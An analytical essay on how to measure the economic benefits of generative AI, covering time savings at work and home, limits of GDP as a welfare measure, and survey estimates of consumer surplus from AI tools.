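Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, looked at what workers do with the time they save. Their study for the Bank of Korea surveyed 5,512 employed people aged 15 to 64 in May and June 2025 and weighted the responses to match the national workforce. Respondents listed their main tasks and reported how AI had changed the weekly hours they spent on each. They also estimated their current output relative to a pre-AI level of 100.

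About 52 percent had used generative AI for work, and 37 percent had done so in the previous week. Those recent users spent 3.8 percent less time working on average, which comes to 1.4 percent across all workers. About half of them saved almost no time, a small group saved more than 20 percent, and some needed more time than before.

The 1.4 percent figure is already large compared with the 2024 forecast. Multiplying Acemoglu's first three inputs gives a forecast saving of 1.24 percent of labour costs after ten years (0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27). If every hour the Koreans reported saving had cut costs, and labour made up 60 percent of costs, TFP would have risen by about 0.8 percent by the middle of 2025.

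But workers who saved more time did not produce more. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, and it remained negligible after Suh and Oh adjusted for occupation, industry and personal characteristics. On-the-job leisure (breaks and idle time) rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of users' time at work. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gain mainly as leisure, perhaps because many have a fixed amount to produce and no reason to exceed it.

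The survey only partly supports that conclusion. The rise of 1.3 points is well short of the 3.8 percent of time that users saved, so some of that time must have gone to other tasks or to shorter days. A worker who used AI to produce more in the same hours would have reported higher output and no time saved. With enough workers like that, the correlation could be zero even though AI had raised total output. Finally, 36 percent of users said their output had fallen, and many of them attributed this to not being used to the tools yet.

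Still, the workers seem to have valued the time. Suh and Oh asked them how AI had changed their job satisfaction, on a scale from −5 to +5. A 10 percent saving in time was associated with a rise of about 0.39 points, and a 10 percent increase in output with a rise of 0.07. These are self-reports, and people who like AI may exaggerate both the time it saves and how happy it makes them. But if the reports are roughly right, AI had made some of these workers better off in a way that output per hour at work doesn't measure, because an easier hour counts the same as a hard one.

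A cost-benefit analysis should count that leisure as a benefit to workers. An analyst could value it at the pay workers would give up for an easier day, which might be above or below their wage. Also counting the saved hours as extra output would count them twice.

Workers may not get the time that AI saves as leisure. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, cite a study by Wei Jiang and colleagues in which people in jobs more exposed to AI worked longer hours. If a firm raises its targets as soon as it introduces AI tools, productivity goes up, but workers may end up more tired.

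### Time saved at home in the United States

Blank and colleagues studied unpaid tasks at home, which productivity statistics leave out almost entirely. They used browsing records from Comscore, which tracks household computers with their owners' consent. Their main comparison covers 42,886 US households in 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and in 2024. A language model sorted about 160,000 websites into three categories: productive (such as job search, education and shopping), leisure and mixed.

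Comparing ChatGPT users with non-users would be misleading. Someone who loses a job might start using ChatGPT for cover letters and spend more time on job sites, but ChatGPT did not cause the extra job hunting. Blank and colleagues therefore predicted who would adopt ChatGPT from the websites each household had used in 2021. Households that spent much of their time on sites whose functions ChatGPT can largely perform, such as Wikipedia or Quizlet, were more likely to try it later. The researchers used only this predicted part of adoption and compared households of similar age and income in the same area.

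By this method, adopting ChatGPT multiplied leisure browsing by about 4.5 and left productive browsing unchanged, which raised the leisure share of browsing by 31 percentage points. Households used ChatGPT itself mostly for work. In the half-hours when they used it, 80 percent of their browsing time went to productive sites, 25 points more than for comparable non-users. Blank and colleagues infer that ChatGPT made productive tasks 76 to 176 percent more efficient and that households spent the time saved on leisure.

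The factor of 4.5 is hard to believe. Households that were one standard deviation more exposed to ChatGPT in 2021 were about 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used it by the end of 2024, and their leisure browsing rose by about 4 percent relative to others. The method attributes that whole 4 percent to the extra 2.5 households in every 100, so the effect on each of them has to be very large. Comscore's data also don't cover phones, so if exposed households were using ChatGPT on phones too, the data undercount new users and the estimate overstates the effect on each.

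The claim that productive browsing stayed the same is also imprecise. The standard error is so large that productive time could have fallen by more than half or nearly tripled. If it did stay the same, the additional leisure browsing can't have replaced productive browsing. Total browsing on these computers rose about 3.5-fold, so the extra time must have come from something the data do not cover, such as television, sleep or chores.

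The estimate of efficiency depends on a model to fill this gap. When rain keeps people indoors and they spend 1 percent more time online, productive browsing rises by 0.93 percent and leisure browsing by 1.37 percent. Productive browsing therefore usually grows about 0.68 times as fast as leisure browsing. Adopters' leisure browsing grew by 1.51 in logs, so productive browsing should have grown by about 1.02. It grew by only 0.01, and the model attributes the shortfall to households finishing their tasks faster:

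(1 − η) × ln(1 + δ) = 0.68 × 1.51 − 0.01 ≈ 1.01

Here δ is the gain in efficiency, and η describes how households respond to it. If η is below 1, they spend less time on a task once they can do it faster.

The upper figure of 176 percent comes from treating the whole left-hand side as the logarithm of the efficiency gain (e^1.01 is about 2.75). The lower figure of 76 percent uses the same convention but assumes that ChatGPT improves leisure browsing half as much as productive browsing. Blank and colleagues call the result a "scaled" gain because it still contains the factor 1 − η. In their middle case, η is about 0.84, so solving for δ itself would imply that productive tasks became about 32 times as efficient at the lower end and around 500 times at the upper end. Gains that large are implausible, so the study is better evidence that efficiency rose than that it doubled.

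The direction still matters for a cost-benefit analysis. When ChatGPT helps someone fix a leaking tap in ten minutes instead of an hour, statistics on output per hour worked don't include the 50 minutes saved. If the household would otherwise have called a plumber, GDP falls by the plumber's fee. If the person spends the free time on a gaming site, some of the gain may show up as that site's advertising revenue, where an analyst measuring the benefits of AI would probably miss it. More time on such sites may or may not be good for people, but they could choose how to spend the time they saved.

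### What tests of paid work measure

Some tests of AI use jobs that people have been paid to do. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

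That is rapid progress in capability, but the score does not measure benefit. It does not show whether clients use the agents, what it costs to find the failures, or what freelancers do with the time they no longer spend on the projects.

Suppose a client would pay a freelancer $600 for a project. The client first tries an AI agent, which costs $20 plus $100 for checking its work, and hires the freelancer if the result isn't good enough. At a success rate of 41.3 percent, the client avoids $248 in fees on average and saves $128 after paying for the agent and the checking. At 15 percent, the client would lose $30 on average, so a fairly large rise from a low success rate can bring no benefit.

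The gain to society is the value of the freelancer's saved time in its next best use, minus the $120 spent on the agent and the checking. It differs from the client's $128 gain because the $248 the client saves in fees is a loss to freelancers. If the freelancer can easily find other work and the time for a project is worth $500, an agent with a score of 41.3 percent saves about $207 of time on average, which exceeds the $120. If other work is scarce and the time is worth only $200, an agent with the same score saves about $83, and the client's decision to try the agent first makes people worse off by $37 in total.

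## Does GDP track welfare when technology changes a great deal?

Statisticians calculate productivity from real GDP, so any fault in real GDP carries over to productivity. Some faults are omissions, such as leisure and unpaid work at home, which statisticians could in principle add. A harder problem comes from the way real GDP combines thousands of goods into one number. This matters little while technology changes slowly, but could matter a great deal when measuring AI's effects over several decades.

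### How statisticians build real GDP

Haircuts and cars have no common physical unit, so statisticians add up growth rates instead. Leaving aside investment, government and trade, the formula for a short period is:

growth of real GDP = sum over all goods of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

If people spend 20 percent of their money on a good and get 1 percent more of it, real GDP rises by 0.2 percent. For longer periods, statisticians chain these growth rates together and update the spending shares at each step.

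Prices also change between one step and the next, so the US Bureau of Economic Analysis averages the results from old and new prices. It uses the Fisher index:

√[(new quantities at old prices ÷ old quantities at old prices) × (new quantities at new prices ÷ old quantities at new prices)]

Suppose people spend 1 percent of their money on translation. Each year, AI cuts the price by 90 percent and people translate three times as much, while the rest of the economy stays the same. The Fisher index rises by 1.1 percent in the first year, 0.3 percent in the second and 0.1 percent in the third. The increases get smaller because spending on translation falls by 70 percent a year, which reduces its weight in the index.

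A new good also has a small weight, because few people have bought it yet. It usually has no weight in the period when it first appears, because statistical offices generally compare only the goods that were on sale in both periods (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, *GDP-B*, 2023).

In an interview with Epoch AI, the economist Philip Trammell describes the resulting life cycle of a good. Its share of spending starts near zero, grows while price cuts bring in many more sales, and shrinks once people have nearly all they want, as has happened with food. Goods in the middle of this cycle therefore dominate real GDP.

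Valuing output at the prices of a fixed base year would not help. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) imagines someone turning the oceans into orange juice. GDP at the old price of orange juice would rise enormously, but people would gain little except free juice.

### Food and string quartets

Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s, died of an infection that cheap antibiotics could probably cure today. Trammell and Jones (2026) use his case in *When GDP Misleads* to argue that having more of the same goods improves a person's life only up to a point, and that long-run progress comes mainly from new and better goods.

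Their main example has two goods, food and string quartets. People can get only a limited amount of satisfaction (economists say "utility") from either. A simple version of their formula is:

satisfaction from a good = quantity ÷ (1 + quantity)

One unit of a good gives utility of 0.5, nine units give 0.9, and no quantity gives more than 1. Suppose people have nine units of food, growing at 5 percent a year, and nothing else, so real GDP also grows at 5 percent. Then someone invents string quartets. People soon have one unit of them, growing at 1 percent a year, and still have all their food.

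A good's share of spending is proportional to its quantity times the satisfaction from one more unit. This product is 0.09 for food and 0.25 for quartets, so quartets account for 74 percent of spending. Real GDP growth falls to about 2.1 percent (0.26 × 5 + 0.74 × 1), although total satisfaction has risen from 0.90 to 1.40.

| Year | Satisfaction, food only | GDP growth, food only | Satisfaction with quartets | GDP growth with quartets |
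|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 5% | 1.40 | 2.1% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 5% | 1.61 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 5% | 1.73 | 1.0% |

In every year, people are better off in the economy with quartets than in the food-only economy, even though its GDP grows more slowly. In the food-only economy, real GDP rises 131-fold over the century, but satisfaction rises by about 11 percent because people already had nearly all the food they wanted.

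This is partly a measurement problem. If statisticians first record quartets when people already have one unit, they miss the gain from zero to one. If they had recorded quartets from the first trace, they would have measured about a ninefold rise in real GDP by the time people had one unit. Even then, the food-only economy would catch up, and after a century its real GDP would be about four times as large as the other economy's.

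The index also depends on the route an economy takes, even between the same starting and ending goods. Suppose the quartets gradually disappear at the end of the century, so that people have just the food they would have had anyway. An index that followed every step perfectly would stand at about 1 percent of its original level. In the economy that never had quartets, it would stand at 131 times its original level.

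Trammell and Jones argue that GDP can't be defended, as it often is, on the grounds that it is meant to measure production rather than welfare. In the example of the vanished quartets, the two economies end up producing identical output, yet their real GDP differs by a factor of more than ten thousand.

### When real GDP is a sound index

Real GDP would track welfare perfectly if everyone had the same unchanging, *homothetic* preferences. With homothetic preferences, a person who prefers one basket of goods to another still prefers it when both baskets are twice as large. People divide their spending in the same proportions however rich they are.

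Trammell shows why this is enough. If preferences are homothetic, satisfaction can be measured on a scale where doubling the quantity of every good doubles satisfaction. Buyers who can't influence prices choose their purchases so that each good's price is proportional to the satisfaction from one more unit of it. A good's share of spending then equals the percentage by which satisfaction rises when people have 1 percent more of that good. Multiplying each good's growth by its share of spending and adding up the results gives exactly the growth of satisfaction, regardless of the order in which the goods grew.

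Real preferences aren't like this. A starving person spends nearly all their money on food, while a billionaire spends hardly any of theirs on it. In the interview with Epoch AI, Trammell imagines an economy that consumes nothing but horses. Any index that doubles when people have twice as much of everything would rise without limit as the number of horses grew, so it would eventually exceed its value for a middle-class American's consumption today. But many people would not swap a modern life for any number of horses.

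Economists have known about this problem since at least the 1970s. Its severity depends on how quickly new goods arrive and how fast their output grows compared with that of old goods.

### Can new goods keep growth down indefinitely?

New goods can grow quickly and pull measured growth up. Semiconductors, for example, are recent and have grown much faster than musical performances. Trammell gives two reasons why a wider variety of goods might still come with slower growth. Researchers have to divide their effort among more products, so each improves more slowly. Producers also learn by making things, so output of a new and expensive good may expand slowly at first.

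He also constructs an economy in which growth never speeds up, even though every good eventually becomes free and unlimited. Each good reaches that point on a different date. By then its share of spending has fallen to zero, and people spend their money on goods whose dates are still to come. The weighted average of growth rates stays the same, so real GDP grows at 400 percent a year throughout (the number depends on the model's arbitrary units). Books are a bit like this. Anyone can open as many free digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

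Trammell suspects that something like this helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady for so long. That is a guess, but the model proves that steady GDP growth is compatible with very fast technological change.

### GDP-B and the value of new and free goods

GDP-B (the B stands for "benefits") repairs the part of the problem that concerns a good's arrival. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the *reservation price*, the price at which a buyer would just decide to buy none of a good. They treat a new good as if it had been on sale at that price all along, so its arrival counts as a price cut that benefits consumers. For free goods, they add users' willingness to accept (WTA) to market income:

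total income = income spent on market goods + compensation for losing the free goods

Facebook is their main example. They asked 2,885 American users to choose between keeping it and giving it up for a month for a payment of $1 to $1,000. To make the choices real, the researchers carried out one in every 200 and checked whether those users stayed off the site. The median user wanted about $42 to give it up for a month, or $506 a year. For 202 million users, this comes to $102 billion a year, on top of a GDP of $19.4 trillion in 2017. Including this amount raises total growth over 2003–2017 from 28.8 to 29.5 percent, or by about 0.05 percentage points a year.

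A second method directly uses the reservation price from before Facebook existed, and the result depends heavily on that price. The preferred estimate of $2,152 a year adds 0.11 percentage points to annual growth. A conservative estimate of $780 would raise growth only from 1.83 to 1.84 percent a year, while a regression that includes the most extreme offers gives $8,126 and growth of 2.20 percent. There are no market data on people refusing Facebook because of its price, so choosing among these estimates is mostly a matter of judgement.

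GDP can even fall when a free good replaces one that people paid for. Brynjolfsson's talk *GDP-B* (2025) uses photography as an example. People took 80 billion photos in 2000 and 1.6 trillion in 2021, while the cost of a photo fell from about 50 cents to nothing. Sales of digital cameras dropped from 121 million in 2010 to 8 million in 2023. GDP reflects the drop in camera sales but not the extra photos. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate from a laboratory study in the Netherlands that better smartphone cameras add about 0.63 percentage points a year to welfare growth.

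His team has since surveyed Americans about hundreds of goods, including ChatGPT, but GDP-B still leaves out a good deal:

- **Harm to other people, and to users themselves.** Brynjolfsson cites a study by Hunt Allcott and colleagues in which a lack of self-control caused 31 percent of social media use.
- **Health, the environment and household production.** The team plans to add these.
- **Substitution between categories.** The surveys allow for someone switching from one map app to another, but not from social media to news. The total for 24 digital categories, about $900 a month per person in preliminary results, may therefore be off.

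It also doesn't solve the problem of the route. Trammell accepts that a perfect survey of this kind would fix the usual difficulty with new goods. In the example, it would recover the ninefold gain when quartets arrive. But the weights in later growth rates would still depend on which goods people happened to have at the time.

### Inferring welfare from the value of a statistical life

Trammell and Jones start from the value of a statistical life (VSL) rather than adding up goods. The VSL is the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of death. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept one more death per 10,000 workers each year, their VSL is $10 million.

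A person who dies loses the satisfaction they expected from the rest of their life, which economists call lifetime utility. Dividing it by the marginal utility of a dollar turns it into money:

VSL = lifetime utility ÷ marginal utility of a dollar

So lifetime utility is the VSL times the marginal utility of a dollar. Nobody can observe that marginal utility, but people's saving gives a clue to how it changes. Someone who saves a dollar gives up its use now and gets the dollar back later with interest. If they are content with the amount they save, the marginal utility of a dollar must be falling at the interest rate minus the rate at which they discount the future for its own sake (their "time preference"). Otherwise they would gain by saving more or less. This gives the formula:

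growth of lifetime utility = growth of VSL + time preference − interest rate

It needs no price index, because higher expected inflation raises both VSL growth and the interest rate, and the two effects cancel out. It also covers everything that makes life worth living, including new goods, cleaner air and political freedom, without requiring a list of them.

For the United States, Trammell and Jones combine VSL estimates for 1940 to 1980, which Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn made from census data, with the $13.7 million that the Department of Transportation used in 2024. They set time preference at 1 percent a year. For the interest rate, they add one percentage point to the yield on short-term government bills, because investors accept a lower return on bills for their convenience.

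| Period | VSL growth per year | Interest rate | Growth of lifetime utility per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6% | 1.5% | 10.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| 1970–1980 | 9.6% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4% | 4.9% | −0.5% |
| 1940–2024 | 6.0% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

Growth of 2.3 percent a year over 84 years makes lifetime utility about seven times as high. If the VSL instead rose in proportion to income, lifetime utility would be about five times as high. Under the conventional method, which applies a fixed utility formula to real consumption, it only about doubles.

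However, an error of one percentage point in any of the three inputs changes the result by one point a year, which compounds to a factor of about 2.3 over 84 years. In the version where the VSL follows income, lifetime utility rises about twelvefold if the right interest rate is the bill yield itself, rises 2.2-fold if the rate is two points higher, and falls by more than half if it is four points higher. Allowing for financial risk, which Trammell and Jones are still working on, can also make this growth negative.

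The VSL series is weak too. In his earlier post *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell notes that the Costa and Kahn figures cover only men aged 18 to 30 with at least some high school education, while the government's figure is not broken down by age or sex. Different methods give very different values, and he worries that little can be learned from joining the two series. The table supports that worry, since it shows lifetime utility growing by 10 percent a year in the 1940s and then falling by about a fifth between 1980 and 2024, when Americans got personal computers, the internet and smartphones. The fall could be real, but a bad join between two data sets seems at least as likely an explanation.

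Even a correct VSL series would have more than one possible explanation. People may have become more averse to death because they stopped believing in heaven, or because they care more about staying alive for others. They may have misjudged the dangers of jobs such as coal mining and later corrected the mistake. Or the marginal utility of a dollar may have fallen faster than savers expected. Trammell treats the result as a little evidence for each of these explanations and for faster growth in utility.

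So the formula is more convincing than the number. It also covers all causes of welfare growth, so to isolate AI's contribution, an analyst would have to estimate what the VSL and interest rates would have been without AI.

### What can be said for GDP

The Cato Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, defends GDP as a guide to living standards. People in richer countries live longer, lose fewer infants, get more education and report higher life satisfaction. Higher income causes some of this, since a richer country can afford better hospitals and cleaner water. The same pattern holds across European regions and American cities.

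In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2010) compared GDP per person with a welfare measure that combines consumption, leisure, inequality and mortality. The two were highly correlated, with important exceptions. On their measure, Western Europe was considerably closer to American living standards than its GDP suggests, and emerging Asia had caught up less.

GDP is also fairly hard to manipulate where statisticians are independent, because they use standard methods and records of actual purchases. Anyone who designs a new welfare index has to make choices that can change the result, as the range from twelvefold growth to a fall of more than half shows. The Cato Institute concedes that authoritarian governments can doctor their GDP figures.

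Its other argument is that GDP understates welfare. It cites Trammell and Jones, but their series is awkward support because it falls after 1980 while real GDP rises. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) reports separate evidence for goods, from a study in which two MIT researchers used AI to track product quality in nearly a century of Sears catalogues. They found that American consumption of goods grew 39-fold between 1900 and 1990, while existing price indexes imply 10.3-fold growth.

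### Would the correlation survive rapid AI progress?

Trammell doesn't dispute that GDP correlates with prosperity across countries, between good and bad years, and over the centuries. He objects that these correlations don't show whether GDP also tracks prosperity across *technology paths*, the different futures that one country could have.

He illustrates this with a world that invents goods one after another. Long-run growth is 5 percent a year if invention stops after one good, 2.5 percent if it stops after two, and 5/*n* percent if it stops after *n*. Each invention makes people better off but slows GDP growth. Yet data from this world would still show the familiar correlations. At any moment, countries with higher GDP can afford more of every available good, recessions are bad, and people are richer than their ancestors.

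AI could make this difference important, because it may change which goods people invent as well as how fast they make them. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, gives an example. An economy makes a single good and grows at 2 percent a year. A breakthrough then automates all production and makes a second good possible. Productivity in both grows at 30 percent a year for 14 years, and people put all the extra capacity into the new good, until they have 66 units of it and one unit of the old. After that, output of the old good doubles every year while output of the new one stays constant. The old good accounts for 1/67 of spending, so real GDP grows at about 1.5 percent a year. Without the new good, real GDP would have grown at 100 percent a year, but people would have been much worse off.

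The commenter Jess Riedel objected that automation explains little of the slowdown in this example, which comes from the shape of people's preferences and would happen in any economy that became rich enough to want the second good. So unless AI arrives just when people start to want slow-growing goods, the past should be a reasonable guide. Trammell agreed that the mechanism is old, but thought the timing need not be a coincidence, because the technology that automates production may also make the new goods possible. Riedel doubted this, since people could already produce most of the goods that an automated economy could make, though at great expense.

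Both of them expect AI to raise GDP growth eventually. Trammell would be surprised if new goods alone cancelled the effect of full automation, and new goods could also add to that effect if their output grew quickly. In his 2026 essay, he gives about even odds that growth peaks at no more than ten times its current rate. The other half of his forecast includes growth many orders of magnitude faster. If real GDP grew 30 percent a year, it would be about 700 times as large after 25 years, and nobody has evidence about what people that rich would want to buy.

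If a safety measure delays an AI service by three months and changes little else, people have nearly the same goods either way. The difference in GDP is then a usable starting point, though it leaves out surplus and externalities. It is less reliable for a rule that changes what AI companies develop over 20 years. If the rule led to more new medicines and less cheap entertainment, GDP might well grow more slowly, and an analyst who counted the difference as a cost could be treating a benefit as a cost.

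## How much more do users gain than they pay?

GDP includes what people pay for AI services, but most users pay nothing. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in October 2026, about 8.5 percent of whom paid. OpenAI was also earning about $1 billion a year from advertising by the end of August. But advertisers pay according to what they expect to sell, so ad revenue is a poor measure of how much ChatGPT helps its users.

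Revenue is better evidence of AI's benefits than spending on compute, because it comes from customers who chose to buy something. How far it understates those benefits depends mainly on consumer surplus, which researchers have tried to measure directly by asking people how much they would need to be paid to give AI up.

### What revenue counts

Revenue is price times quantity, which is only one part of the gain to society:

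gain to society = revenue + consumer surplus − cost of supply − net harm to others

Revenue therefore understates the gain when consumer surplus is larger than the last two items together, and overstates it when consumer surplus is smaller.

A price cut can lower revenue while raising welfare. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices and discounts cut Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Customers saved roughly what the company lost, so the gain to society did not fall, and it rose if the lower prices led to extra use worth more than it cost to supply.

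Market power can make revenue overstate the gain. The invented service charged its million users $5 a month, took in $5 million a month and created a surplus of $26 million. If it had no rivals, it could charge $200. The 900,000 light users would leave, and the 100,000 heavy users would stay and pay the most they were willing to pay. Monthly revenue would quadruple to $20 million, but the total surplus would fall to $19.7 million and users would get none of it.

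Revenue also overstates the gain when a company takes sales from a rival. Suppose a user pays $20 a month for a chatbot they value at $50, then switches to one at the same price that they value at $52. The second company's monthly revenue rises by $20, but if the two chatbots cost the same to run, the gain to society is $2. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) describes OpenAI regaining ground on Anthropic with new models and aggressive price cuts, so some of OpenAI's revenue growth may have come at Anthropic's expense. Adding up the whole industry's revenue avoids this error for switches between AI companies, but not for sales that AI companies take from translators or stock-photo agencies.

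Finally, revenue includes payments for harmful uses of AI, such as writing a fraudster's messages. The stolen money only moves from the victim to the fraudster, but the time and computing used for the theft are a loss to society.

### The small share that innovators keep

Inventors usually keep only a small part of what their inventions are worth, because competitors copy them and prices fall. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American businesses outside farming kept about 2.2 percent of the total surplus from innovation between 1948 and 2001, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

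Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured about 7 percent of the surplus in the first year, and that their extra profits then shrank by 20 percent a year as patents expired and rivals caught up. Society keeps the benefit of the invention after the profits have gone. If we discount future gains at 9 percent a year, the innovator's share of the whole is:

0.07 × 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.20) ≈ 0.022

At a share of 2.2 percent, every dollar of innovators' extra profit corresponds to about $45 of total gain. Multiplying AI companies' profits by 45 would be rash, though, because the share varies so much between industries. According to NBER, a drug company with a strong patent may capture a large fraction of the gains from a new medicine, while better weather forecasting relies on public knowledge and benefits everyone. The 2.2 percent also refers only to profit above the normal return on investment,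 and this extra profit is usually a small part of revenue.

The same uncertainty makes it hard to infer AI's benefits from AI companies' valuations. Nordhaus calculated that if internet and computer companies had been able to keep 90 percent of the gains from their faster progress during the dot-com boom, their value would have risen by about $6 trillion, which is close to the actual increase between 1995 and 2000. With his own estimates of what innovators keep, the increase would have been only $400 billion. In November 2026, The Straits Times reported that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and that Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion. Investors who accept such valuations may expect AI to bring enormous benefits, or they may expect these companies to keep an unusually large share of more ordinary benefits.

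### Asking people what they would take to give AI up

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses a survey instead of prices. For an April 2026 paper, its researchers and their colleagues asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a payment. Each person saw one offer, chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500, and answered yes or no.

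The answers measure willingness to accept (WTA), which is already net of the price and so equals consumer surplus. The researchers multiplied the mean WTA by the number of users and by 12 months.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Mean WTA for one month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median WTA for one month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
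| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

(The paper's text also gives the 2025 median as $2.27.)

The mean is about eleven times the median in 2026 because a minority of users want a great deal of money to give up AI. The mean is still the right figure for calculating a total in dollars, but it is a poor measure of a typical user's gain. If every user had the median value, the total would be about $16 billion a year instead of $172 billion.

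How often people use AI was the best predictor of how much they wanted. With other characteristics held constant, the median for regular users was about $37 a month higher than for infrequent ones. Using AI at work added about $9, and having a paid subscription added only about $3. The amount people pay is a poor guide to how much they gain, because a subscriber who gets $60 of value for $20 should ask for $40, the same as a free user who gets $40 of value. Some subscribers also have employers who pay for them.

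The paper found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and people who used several tools did not value them significantly more than people who used one. The researchers think this may be because the tools are good substitutes for each other. If so, most of the $172 billion is the value of having some AI tool, and users would lose much less if any one tool disappeared.

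### How fast the surplus is growing

Surplus rose by $56 billion between the two surveys. About $31 billion of that came from higher valuations, $19 billion from more users, and the remaining $5 billion from the two together. (The paper's conclusion says that the number of users grew by 21 percent, but the counts in its own table give 17 percent.)

Part of the growth in users comes from the timing of the data. The researchers took the number of users from another survey, by Alexander Bick and colleagues, and combined the July 2025 valuations with a usage rate of 48 percent from February of that year. By August 2025 the rate was 55 percent. Using that rate would have raised the July 2025 total to $133 billion and lowered growth in the total up to March 2026 from 48 percent to about 29 percent. The March total uses a rate from the previous November, so it may be somewhat too low as well.

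In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab repeated the survey with 2,000 people and raised its estimate to $183 billion a year. Individual valuations had fallen slightly since March, so the whole increase came from growth in the number of users, which must have exceeded 6 percent. The fall could be a chance difference between samples, or the newest users may value AI less than early users do, which would lower the average even if nobody had changed their mind.

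Earlier figures are harder to fit into this trend. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* quotes an article by two of the researchers, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, who put the surplus at $97 billion for 2024. In a survey of 502 people that December, the median user would have given up AI for a month for 52 cents. Over the next 15 months, the median rose more than twentyfold, but the total less than doubled. Most of the total comes from the users who value AI most, and their answers changed much less.

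### From yes-or-no answers to a mean

Nobody in the survey stated an amount. The researchers know only that a person who refused $50 wanted more than $50, so they need a model to get from these answers to a mean. They assume that the probability of accepting an offer of *p* dollars is

Pr(accept) = Λ(α + β ln p)

Here Λ is the logistic function, Λ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The constant α sets the overall level of acceptance, and β sets how quickly acceptance rises with the size of the offer. Half of all users accept when α + β ln p = 0, so the median is *m* = e^(−α/β). The share of users who refuse an offer can then be written as

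share refusing = 1 ÷ (1 + (p/m)^β)

The mean is the area under this curve. A user who wants $300 refuses every offer below $300 and accepts every offer above it, so that user contributes exactly $300 to the area. The researchers stop at their highest offer, $500:

mean WTA = area under the refusal curve from $0 to $500

Anyone who wants more than $500 therefore counts as wanting exactly $500. The researchers call this conservative, because a higher cap would give a higher mean. But the mean may have no upper limit. At high prices, the share refusing is close to (m/p)^β, so doubling the price divides the share by 2^β. The band between $2,000 and $4,000 is twice as wide as the band between $1,000 and $2,000, and its height is lower by a factor of about 2^β, so its area is about 2^(1−β) times as large. If β is greater than 1, each band is smaller than the one before and the total stays finite.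 If β is 1 or less, the bands never shrink, so the mean grows without limit as the cap rises.

The paper doesn't report β for this curve, but the published median of $11.48, mean of $124.50 and cap of $500 imply that it is about 0.41. The paper's regressions support this value. In the regression that adjusts only for demographics, multiplying the offer by 2.7 (one unit of ln p) makes people 8.7 percentage points more likely to accept on average, and a curve with β = 0.41 gives 8.5 points. The same method gives a β of about 0.36 for the 2025 survey. Because β is below 1 in both years, the untruncated mean is infinite, and the choice of cap largely determines the published totals.

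| Highest value counted | Share refusing at that value | Mean WTA for one month | Consumer surplus per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 17.5% | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | 13.8% | about $201 | about $279 billion |
| $2,000 | 10.8% | about $322 | about $446 billion |

The second and third rows extend the fitted curve beyond any amount the researchers offered. An infinite mean shows that a logistic curve in the logarithm of price is the wrong shape for very high values, where the survey has no data.

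The curve already seems too high at $500. It implies that 17.5 percent of users would refuse that offer, but the researchers report that 12 percent did. With seven offers and 1,908 people, about 270 would have seen the $500 offer, and about 33 of them refused it. Chance could easily move the share in a group that size by two points, but probably not by the 5.5 points that separate the two figures.

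The difference matters because users who would refuse $500 contribute $88 of the $124.50 mean on the fitted curve (0.175 × $500), or about 70 percent. If the true share is 12 percent, they contribute $60. The mean would fall by less than the $28 difference, because most of the users no longer counted in this group would still want fairly large sums. With a 12 percent share, raising the cap from $500 to $1,000 could add at most $60 to the mean (0.12 × $500), for a total of no more than $255 billion a year. The $279 billion in the table is therefore probably too high even if the cap should be $1,000.

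The choice of cap affects the mean's growth rate less than its level. With a $1,000 cap, the mean would have been about $161 in 2025 and would have grown by 25 percent by March 2026, compared with 27 percent under the $500 cap.

### How far to trust the answers

The choices in the survey were hypothetical. Nobody received $100 or gave up ChatGPT for a month, so respondents lost nothing by refusing a generous offer on a whim or accepting a low one without thinking about what the month would be like. The researchers accept that this may bias the results, but argue that any bias is probably present in each survey, which makes the changes over time more informative than the levels. That is reasonable for surveys a few months apart, but the bias might change as people learn how much they depend on these tools.

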